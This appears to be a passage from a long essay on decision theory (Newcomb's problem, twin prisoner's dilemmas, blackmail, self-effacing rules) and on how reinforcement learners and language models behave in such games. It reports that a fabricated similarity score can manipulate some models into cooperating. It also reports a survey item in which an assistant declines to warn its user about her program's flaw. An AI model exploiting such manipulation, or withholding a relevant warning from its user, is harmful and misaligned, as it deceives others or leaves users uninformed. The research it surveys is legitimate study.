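Copies that care less about each other stay silent less reliably. If Twinky gives her clone's years half the weight of her own, she should stay silent only if she thinks the chance that her clone will stay silent is above about 42%. Two such copies that each expect the other to confess will both confess. An engineer who uses this design therefore has to set the weight high enough or make sure that the copies expect each other to stay silent.

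Strong enough pride protects Donald from blackmail in a similar way. Suppose that exposure would cost him $100,000 and that his blackmailer, Stormy, demands $10,000 to keep quiet. He should refuse to pay if ruining her along with himself is worth more than $90,000 to him. If Stormy would lose $50,000 when he refused and her blackmail became public, she expects to gain from threatening him only if she is more than 5/6 sure that he will pay. His pride therefore protects him as long as she thinks he is likely enough to refuse. If she misjudges him and makes the threat, he will refuse and lose $90,000 more than if he had paid. He would prefer that to paying, but an engineer who had built him to save money would not.

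Twinky's silence shortens her clone's sentence, by nine years if the clone stays silent and by five if the clone confesses. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, leaving $1,000 in the clear box helps nobody, so even a causal agent who cares about others takes both boxes.

### What a system learns from rewards

Developers of modern AI systems seldom write such instructions or concerns into a program by hand. They score what a system does and use training to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The resulting algorithm depends on the scoring and the training method, and may not be the one the developers would have chosen.

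Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied systems that keep an estimate of the reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the environments they considered, rewards depend on the system's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each action) as well as on its actions. In their everyday example, if a self-driving car chose at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and careful driving would probably do better. But once a model that drives carefully is common, people learn that they can cut in front of it, and its journeys get longer.

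Bell and colleagues prove that if such a system settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every action it still takes must be at least as good as the alternatives *given that policy*. In other words, the policy must be ratifiable, unlike any of the buyer's options in the seller's game. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 if the predictor fills it, which happens with the same probability that the system takes only the opaque box.

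| Probability of taking one box | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, the reward for taking both boxes is 5 higher than the reward for taking one. A system that tries both actions therefore learns to take both boxes more often, and its average reward falls as it does. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, although it is the worst in the table.

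The system is in effect running the experiment in which the engineer tosses a coin on Wednesday. It varies its act while its policy stays nearly the same, so the predictor's behaviour also stays nearly the same, and the system learns the causal value of each act. To learn that one-boxing is the better policy, it would have to vary the policy and compare the totals.

A learner can still end up taking one box. If it stops trying two-boxing, it may never find out that taking both boxes gives a higher reward. It will also learn to take one box if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, even when the system chooses at random. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing would then be followed by an average reward of 9.9 and two-boxing by 5.1, so the system would learn the evidential values from its rewards. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI systems, because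 someone with the source code may know a system's probabilities but not be able to foresee each random choice.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the problem Death in Damascus, a man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict his policy, has already chosen where to wait for him. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. A common kind of learner always picks the action that currently looks best, except when it occasionally explores by acting at random. It can't choose evenly between the cities, so it never converges on a policy if it keeps exploring. The causal bettor who went back and forth between the Yankees and the Red Sox had a similar difficulty.

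### A language model trained against its own copies

Bell and colleagues also show that when a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent that follows the same policy, that policy is ratifiable only if it forms a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing alone. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to confess.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, describes this happening to a language model. The experimenters trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 short stories in which it plays against another instance of itself that has read the same text. In one story, two stallholders each decide whether to hold their price (cooperate) or slash it (defect). Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and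 the cooperator loses 1. So cooperating lowers a copy's own score by one point and raises the other copy's by two.

In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to a story. The experimenters scored each answer by how it would have done, on average, against the other 15, and reinforced answers that beat the group's average. If 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores 0.47, a defecting one scores 1.60, and the group averages 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. Training favors defection in the same way for any mixture of the two. At first the model often reasoned its way to cooperation, but after 70 steps the training had converged and the model had learned to defect.

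Average rewards fell during the training, and one reader of the note thought this meant the method was broken. The reply was that the method improves a model's answers assuming the other copies stay the same. The trained model would score higher than the original against any fixed opponent. This is the causal calculation for each copy, but it leaves both worse off because the training changes both.

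A developer can avoid this by rewarding each answer with the pair's total points. The total is 2 if both copies cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does, so cooperating adds a point whatever the other copy does. According to the reply, AI companies probably already use shared rewards when they train agents to work in groups. Sharing rewards amounts to Schwarz's design with equal concern for the twin, except that the concern is built into the score instead of the agent's feelings. It has the same limit, since Newcomb's problem has no second player whose gains could count toward the total.

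Readers of the note disagreed about what else a model would learn from shared rewards. One expected it to favor evidential or functional decision theory more, because those are the main theories that support cooperating with a copy. Another thought it could instead learn to consider each problem from its developer's perspective. Such a model would act like the causal engineer's successor algorithm, at least if its developer accepted the causal rule.

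The score can also come from an overseer who has her own decision-theoretic views. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency*, points out that two decision theories are then involved. The agent uses one to choose how to get a high score, and the overseer uses the other to calculate the expected utility of the agent's acts. Suppose an overseer who accepts the evidential rule scores the choice in Newcomb's problem without looking in the box. She gives 990,000 points for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. The act causes the score, so a system that uses a causal algorithm to maximize its score takes one box.

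### Agents that compare whole policies

A system can also avoid learning to two-box if it evaluates policies directly. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that does this. An infra-Bayesian agent can treat several descriptions of the world as possible without assigning probabilities to them. It values each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable description, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

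In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore makes a full box more probable by 2α − 1. By Sjölander's condition, one-boxing is the better policy when this increase is more than $1/$10, so when α is above 0.55. In 1,000 simulated rounds at each setting, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

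Aryal and colleagues say that their agent selects the optimal action for the correct reason, whereas an evidential agent takes one box without modelling the causal structure properly. Their test supports little of this, because they gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on its policy. The agent had nothing to learn, and any program that compared the average winnings of whole policies would have chosen the same way. A causal theorist would add that an engineer makes this same comparison before the prediction.

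The agent did learn in another experiment, which had no predictor. It chose repeatedly between two levers, one of which gave a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, pulling that lever also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% suffered this loss in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right probability each did so in 4%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it a median of 39.6 points short of the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probability. Here too, the algorithm an engineer should install depends on the world she expects.

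### Language models that are told they resemble their partner

Large language models learn from rewards and from human writing, which includes a great deal about prisoner's dilemmas. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how these models treat a partner that resembles them. They had nine models play a single round of the dilemma, told each model how similar it was to the other player, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each setting. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

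| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from never to always, reaching "always" at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both acts throughout, with cooperation rising slowly |

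The cooperating models' written reasoning suggests that they weren't acting out of concern for the other player, which is the motive in Schwarz's design. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Each model's own gain was an important consideration in every setting, while the combined welfare of both players was mostly absent. The argument that one should cooperate because similar players will choose alike became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Even at 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, and defected because defection was dominant.

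Many models treated the score as the probability, r, that the other player would make the same choice. This leaves open what the other player does if it doesn't match, and the models most often assumed that it would confess. With Schwarz's prison terms, silence then leads to an expected sentence of 10 − 9r years and confession to five years, so silence is better once r exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. A few models instead assumed that a player who didn't match would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to about 71%. Two models can therefore both reason evidentially and still act differently at the same score.

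The models were much worse at judging whether a score was informative. In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing the two players' answers to a set of questions. The subject of the questions made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when told that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which give no information about the other player. DeepSeek and Gemma generally did not, but at a score of 100% they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Even the evidential rule gives a player no reason to cooperate when the score is uninformative, so some of this behaviour is a mistake under either rule.

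It also leaves the models open to manipulation, because anyone who can invent a high similarity score could get such a model to cooperate and then defect against it. The wording also mattered. Some models cooperated much less when the instructions described the score as a measure of difference, and three cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Ten answers per setting is a small sample, and several of the models were small or inexpensive versions, so the exact percentages may not hold for stronger systems. The games were also short descriptions with points at stake, and a model that cooperates in one might act differently as an agent handling somebody's money.

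### Asking models which theory they accept

Games show how a model acts, but not which rule it would endorse if asked. In 2024, Oesterheld and other researchers published a set of questions that covers both knowledge and attitudes. Some questions have right answers, such as those about what the causal rule recommends in a given case. Another 130 ask what the model itself would do or believe, and each answer counts as agreeing with the evidential rule, the causal rule, both or neither. As the forum post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts, the study found that models that scored better on the knowledge questions, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box.

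Later models have continued this trend. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that found more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. The forum post reports that the major models of early 2026 took one box and also smoked in the smoking lesion problem. Those answers fit both functional decision theory and an evidential theory that uses the tickle defence. When *Kimi likes causal decision theory more* asked openly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

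Some of the attitude questions are hard to interpret. In one, given in a comment under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will learn to act as causal decision theory recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as agreement with the causal rule, but someone who rejected that rule might also see no duty to warn her. And an engineer who accepted the rule might well want the warning, since she wouldn't want to install the causal algorithm in a system that others will predict.

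The trend doesn't by itself show that better reasoners are discovering that the causal rule is false, because training can change which theory a model favors without giving it better reasons. After its 70 steps of playing against copies, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and only two moved the other way. It called cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 18 of 20 answers, compared with none before. It still answered just under 90% of the knowledge questions correctly, so the change wasn't just a loss of knowledge about what the theories recommend.

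The training was deliberately artificial, and the note doesn't claim that ordinary training has an effect of this size. Still, it shows that a model's stated theory can result from how somebody scored its behaviour. One reader suspected another influence, that models name functional decision theory because people who ask about such a specialised subject tend to favour it.

Kundu and colleagues also say that their experiments are unlikely to settle how an ideally rational agent should decide, and that a causal theorist who regards similarity as mere correlation would defect at any score. A developer can use all of these findings to predict what her system will do and to choose how to train it. If she accepts the causal rule, she should still avoid a training method that makes her systems defect against each other, because she is choosing for all the copies at once and knew before any experiment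 that two copies earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

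## Can a rule be right if it advises against its own use?

A developer who accepts the causal rule but avoids training her systems to follow it may seem inconsistent. If a rule is correct, one might expect a machine that always obeyed it to be a good machine to build. Critics turn this expectation into an argument against causal decision theory:

1. When others will examine an agent's algorithm, causal decision theory can recommend not running the causal algorithm.
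2. A correct rule would recommend running the algorithm that always obeys it.
3. Therefore, causal decision theory is not correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Causal decision theorists accept premise 1, since the engineer used only their rule when she decided on Monday to install a one-boxing algorithm. They therefore have to reject premise 2, which Garfinkel calls No Self-Effacement.

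That premise is too strong. Someone could fine every agent that ran the correct rule's algorithm, whichever rule that was. No rule that judges installations by their results would then recommend installing its own algorithm. Anyone who wants to keep the premise has to exclude cases like this one.

Greene excludes problems whose rewards and penalties make essential reference to the theory an agent follows. Such problems don't show that a theory is wrong, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu treatment would not show that the treatment doesn't work. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in it. Newcomb's problem meets Greene's requirement and is fair in this sense, because the predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whatever her reasons.

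Nobody has yet defined fairness precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a troublesome game that penalises anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their functional decision theorist. The penalty depends only on what a player does, but Fiona always incurs it, while followers of other theories may not.

Even when limited to fair problems, No Self-Effacement counts against the causal rule in Newcomb's problem. It also counts against the evidential rule, because an evidential engineer would install an algorithm that pays the driver in the desert, and the evidential algorithm would refuse to pay.

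### A robbery, and a theory for judging everything

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Barnett quotes a shortened version of his example in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. A man breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens his safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. Refusing is dangerous, but so is opening the safe, because the robber may kill the family to stop them from reporting his licence plate number. The owner takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, then asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on the owner, so the robber can only flee.

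Parfit holds that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory. If he is right, every plausible theory sometimes recommends that an agent stop following it for a while, even when nobody is penalising agents simply for following it.

Utilitarianism offers a similar case that doesn't involve drugs or predictors. A utilitarian whose calculations make people distrust her may do more good if she stops calculating. Garfinkel's impression is that most philosophers consider this a weak reason to reject utilitarianism. He cites the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on consequentialism, which states that a criterion can be self-effacing without refuting itself.

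Yudkowsky and Soares find self-effacement harder to accept in a theory of rationality than in a moral theory. In a passage that *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* quotes, they imagine people hiding decision theory textbooks so that their loved ones don't adopt the "correct" theory and do worse. A person may expect morality to require sacrifices, but instrumental rationality is about achieving her own goals. Still, utilitarianism also has a goal, wellbeing, and a utilitarian might have reason to hide the ethics textbooks, so the parallel seems sound. In both cases, a standard that judges acts by their results can recommend a way of choosing that sometimes leads to worse acts.

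MacAskill's global causal decision theory extends that standard to everything we can assess, including acts, characters, beliefs, sets of rules and algorithms. In each category, the right option is the one with the highest causal expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because others may be able to tell what she is like or may offer her more chances to cooperate if she has cooperated before. MacAskill objects to calling such a person's cooperation "rational irrationality", because only the act is irrational, not the disposition behind it.

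He contrasts this approach with a form of rule-consequentialism, a moral theory that judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set. If a theory of rationality worked the same way, any act the best algorithm produced would count as rational, so No Self-Effacement would follow. On the global view, the premise fails whenever somebody can read the algorithm, because the algorithm then has effects that its acts don't have.

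One drawback of the global view is that nobody can satisfy all its verdicts. Against a good predictor, an agent can't both have the right algorithm and take the right boxes. MacAskill can answer that no one chooses an algorithm and chooses boxes at the same moment.

### Judging an act by the algorithm behind it

Several philosophers reject this separation and judge whether an act is rational by the merits of the algorithm or plan behind it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier described a "constrained maximiser", an agent who considers which acts it would have been best to plan. As Greene restates the proposal, an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximises expected utility at an earlier time. The proposal doesn't specify which earlier time counts. A player who evaluates her plans from before the prediction should take one box, but if she evaluates them from a time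 after it, a two-boxing plan is better by $1,000.

In 1993, Gauthier retreated to a weaker view, on which carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if he had never committed himself to it. The hitchhiker should still pay, because without his plan he would have died in the desert. A player facing MacAskill's bomb shouldn't take Left, because she would have lost only $100 if she had never planned to. But as Greene notes, the weaker view leaves agents open to threats. Suppose Donald has committed himself to letting his secret come out rather than paying Stormy $10,000, and she threatens him anyway. Keeping his commitment would cost him $100,000, so on this view he should pay, and a blackmailer who understands that has no reason to leave him alone.

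Greene finds a similar problem in later proposals about when the agent should evaluate her plans. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps the resolutions she has actually made, so she takes both boxes if she first hears about the game after the prediction. Under Meacham's "cohesive" theory, the agent follows the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence. But someone without evidence doesn't know the date, so on a causal version of the theory, her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that the prediction is still to come. If she puts that probability below about one in a thousand, she should take both boxes.

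Greene's own approach is modelled on drug trials, in which researchers vary the treatment, control for other factors and measure the difference. Experiments in decision theory are imaginary, and someone has to choose what to vary. As with the engineer's two coin-toss experiments, varying the act favours two-boxing, while varying the decision theory that players adopt before the forecast favours one-boxing. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if it counts an act as rational when the most successful decision theory recommends it.

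The motivation is that false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, and it would be odd if being rational did too. Greene borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer and recommends picking at random, which wins half the time. Most people say heads and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule available for such a game is a rational rule, whatever the reasoning behind it.

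A causal theorist can accept all these results and still ask why a theory's success should decide whether an act is rational. Greene concedes that someone who cares only about the effects of acts has no puzzle to solve and should accept that rational agents sometimes do badly. Success-first theory also has a cut-off much like that of the causal engineer's successor algorithm. If the predictor made its forecast before the player was born, no theory she adopts can have affected it. Greene thinks an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the player rather than her own rationality.

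### Changing a function or changing a policy

Functional decision theory has no such cut-off. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one of them shows that 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336, the other almost certainly shows the same, although neither affects the other. The player asks what would be true if her decision function had a given output, and she changes the prediction to match. The value of an act a is

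Σ P(o | do(output of the decision function = a)) × u(o)

where o ranges over the possible outcomes. If Newcomb's predictor models her decision function, this gives the same values as the evidential calculation, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't model anybody's decisions. Its probability stays the same whatever the function's output, so she smokes.

To show that the predictor in Newcomb's problem differs from the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments. She would gladly commit to one-boxing before the prediction, but would refuse to commit to giving up smoking.

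As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, their theory satisfies No Self-Effacement in fair problems. They illustrate this with a blackmailer who has a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts payment. A victim who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a victim who would refuse loses $900 on average. Fiona therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand. She doesn't want to switch to the causal rule for this one choice either, because she reasons that a decision function that made the switch would attract more blackmail.

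Barnett gets the same answer in Newcomb's problem from an ordinary causal graph. Policy-based causal decision theory, as Barnett calls it, sets the agent's policy, much like the calculation that MacDermott and colleagues call updateless. The value of an act is

Σ P(o | do(policy = take a in this problem)) × u(o)

The forecast depends causally on the policy, so the player should take one box. Barnett prefers supposing that the agent had a different policy, which may be false but isn't contradictory, to supposing that a function had a different output. A mathematical function has only one output for a given input, so supposing that it has another is contradictory, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the worse act pays a fortune. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this difficulty as technical rather than philosophical.

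Barnett agrees with Joyce that the argument from riches takes the wrong perspective on the player's choice. Barnett's own case for one-boxing is that choosing one box also means choosing to have been the kind of agent that takes one box, and the predictor responded to what kind of agent the player was. A causal theorist will reply that the player can't choose on Wednesday what she was like on Tuesday. Barnett accepts that the player's act does not influence the forecast, but appeals to the intuition that a reliable forecast of her choice is still relevant to it.

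Functional decision theory and Barnett's theory both differ from the evidential rule in a case about termites. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying proves that there are no termites, so the evidential rule recommends paying. But if 1% of houses have termites, owners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while owners who would refuse lose $10,000. Both theories recommend refusing, because neither the owner's decision function nor her policy affects the termites.

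| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Evidential rule (without the tickle defence) | One box | Both boxes | Abstain |
| Success-first, functional and policy-based theories | One box | One box | Smoke |

Barnett's theory judges acts by policies without requiring people to act as if they had always planned well, though Barnett recognises that it might seem to require this. Suppose that a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550, but anyone who registered last year gets $100 off. The best plan was to register and then join. Someone who can't remember whether she registered, and thinks the probability that she did is p, expects to gain 100p − 50 dollars by joining, so she should join only if p is at least one half. Barnett's theory gives the same answer because it treats last year's registration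 as independent of the policy she is choosing now.

The theory's treatment of Parfit's robbery is less convincing. Taking the drug and then behaving wildly is the owner's best available plan, so Barnett holds that the owner stays rational even while behaving wildly. But in Parfit's story the drug brings a risk that the owner will harm his children before the police arrive. Harming them would do nothing to protect the family, and no good policy would recommend it. The owner accepts this risk because the drug can't make him immune to threats without creating it. Even on a policy-based theory, then, it can be best to stop following the theory for a quarter of an hour. Defenders of No Self-Effacement could exclude the robbery on the grounds that the robber reacts to how the owner seems and can't accurately predict what he will do. That would limit the premise to cases with good predictors.

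### "Don't Make Things Worse"

In their 2019 discussion, Garfinkel and Bensinger disagreed about whether self-effacement matters more than a principle Garfinkel calls Don't Make Things Worse. Under this principle, a decision isn't rational if it would definitely make things worse. MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs principle is very similar.

No rule that gives sensible advice about what to install can satisfy both No Self-Effacement and Don't Make Things Worse. Before the prediction in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the causal, evidential and functional theories all recommend installing an algorithm that will leave $1,000 behind when it sees the million. If the best algorithm to install produces only rational acts, leaving the $1,000 is rational. But under Don't Make Things Worse, leaving it is irrational, because the player can see that doing so will cost her $1,000. The causal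 rule therefore violates No Self-Effacement, and functional decision theory violates Don't Make Things Worse.

Garfinkel gave up No Self-Effacement and saw nothing very odd in rationally committing to act irrationally later. He imagined a transparent box that contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the player to open it and a bomb if not. The predictor is wrong about once in a trillion times. Garfinkel thought it would be deeply irrational to open the box on seeing the bomb. But he thought it would be rational, before the prediction, to take a pill that turned the player into someone who would open it even then, since this would almost certainly win the million.

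Bensinger said self-consistency was a secondary issue. His main objection to the causal rule was that its followers get less utility, even if they can rewrite themselves. Garfinkel asked how he was measuring utility. If only causal effects count, the successor algorithm can't, by definition, do worse than functional decision theory. It can do worse if correlations with past predictions also count, but someone who accepts the causal rule has no reason to count them.

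Bensinger proposed comparing actual average utility instead of expected utility. Garfinkel replied that a gambler who takes bad bets and gets lucky isn't rational. Luck matters less in an average over many players, but then somebody has to decide which players to compare. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that.

Bensinger also considered the successor algorithm the worst of both worlds, because it earns less than functional decision theory and gives up Don't Make Things Worse, which he took to be the main attraction of the causal rule. Garfinkel thought the causal rule keeps that attraction, because the successor's sacrifices are still irrational under it.

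A third participant doubted that people's intuitions are fine-grained enough to separate acts from policies. "A rational person would not take a decision that definitely makes things worse" sounds about as plausible as Garfinkel's version. But it is false if rational people follow the causal rule when they choose what sort of person to be. If the intuition was about rational people, it doesn't fully support the causal rule. Garfinkel answered that his intuition about acts was far stronger than any he had about policies.

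The same participant suggested that perhaps no rule is uniquely correct. No decision rule satisfies every attractive principle, just as no voting system has every property we would like. Garfinkel accepted this as a possibility but preferred to give up one of the principles. Similarly, people who discover that a politician can't be both incompetent and a successful schemer give up one of those beliefs rather than conclude that the politician doesn't exist.

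He doubted that either side could do much more than present its intuitions, but cases without reliable predictors may help. People already accept that in some of these cases, such as Parfit's robbery and the utilitarian who stops calculating, a standard can recommend choosing by some method other than applying the standard itself. It is hard to think of one in which a selfish agent should knowingly choose the worse of two certain outcomes. This difference is a reason to give up No Self-Effacement first, although a functional decision theorist can reply that predictors are what make the difference.

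### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The argument has continued on blogs and forums. An August 2025 post claimed in its title that many critiques of functional decision theory stem from confusion about Newcomb-like problems. In June 2026, a philosophy blogger took the opposite view in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*.

The blogger distinguishes beneficial dispositions from rational ones, and accepts that something like functional decision theory may describe the beneficial ones. In one example, a predictor with 99.9% accuracy puts everyone into a deep sleep and wakes only those it expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. This disposition makes a person much more likely to wake up, but the blogger thinks anyone who has been awake for thirty years would be crazy to act on it. On this view, decision theory is about which choices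 are rational, and how to program an AI system is a separate question.

A functional decision theorist won't accept that distinction without an argument, because it is the one in dispute. The blogger's complaint that the theory has no definite content is more damaging, because a theory can't satisfy No Self-Effacement if it doesn't settle what its followers should do. A predictor rarely runs an exact copy of the player's decision function, so she usually has to work out what a different function would output if her own gave an output that it can't give. She could use the probability that the two outputs match, but that makes the theory a kind of evidential theory. If a gene caused both two-boxing and an empty box, she would take only one box, because doing so would be evidence that she didn't have the gene.

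MacAskill had raised related problems in 2019. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do well by asking where players come from. It would not model anyone's decision function, so on the most natural reading the functional theorist should take both boxes. Demski suggested accepting this, but MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its original appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He also imagines a physical process that gradually becomes more complicated until it counts as a predictor, so that at some point a tiny change would switch the theory's advice from two boxes to one.

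He doubts there is even a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. In his example, one calculator puts a minus sign in front of every answer that another gives without one. They run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" on both, and the same algorithm if it means the opposite on one of them. A reader of the 2026 post answered that these calculators run the same algorithm with different labels, and that the philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a way to decide such cases. Chalmers's proposal might establish when two systems run the same algorithm, but a player facing an imperfect predictor also needs to know how a merely similar algorithm would behave.

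The blogger adds that no academic decision theorist accepts functional decision theory, although many beginners find something like it intuitive. Expert opinion is some evidence against the theory, but Greene suggests that opinion is divided because philosophers tend to compare acts, while many people who work on AI compare whole theories. If so, some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

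Two LessWrong posts followed in July 2026, *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. The name "commitment theory" would suit much of what the two sides agree on, since a causal theorist has no objection to a theory of which commitments to make and can use her own rule to work out such a theory. But the name doesn't fit everything Yudkowsky and Soares claimed. They presented functional decision theory as a rival account of rational action, and they hold that a hitchhiker who never thought about commitments should still pay the driver once he is safely in town.

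### Whether they would build different systems

If the predictor will examine the finished system, every theory considered here implies that the engineer should install a one-boxing algorithm. She should also make her robot pay the driver. In 2019, Garfinkel tentatively thought that the rival rules differ little in practice about what to build into AI systems. Bensinger said that his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied decision theory mainly to understand intelligence and good reasoning, rather than to select a theory for future systems. Neither thought that choosing a rule would settle a system's design.

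Causal and functional engineers can build different systems when somebody has already made the forecast. In the example of ten games, five of which had their boxes packed before the installation, the causal engineer installs the successor algorithm, which takes both boxes in those five. The functional engineer asks how the predictor forecast her choice. If it modelled her decision function, she installs an algorithm that always takes one box. If it relied only on something like her nationality, she agrees with the causal engineer about the five older games. The two therefore disagree in practice only when somebody modelled the designer's reasoning before she had finished designing.

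They might also teach their systems different things. A functional engineer can give her system the theory she accepts, and if the theory is as stable as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the system will have no reason to abandon it. A causal engineer can let her system know that leaving the $1,000 behind is irrational by her standard, but she has to make sure that this knowledge never changes what the system does.
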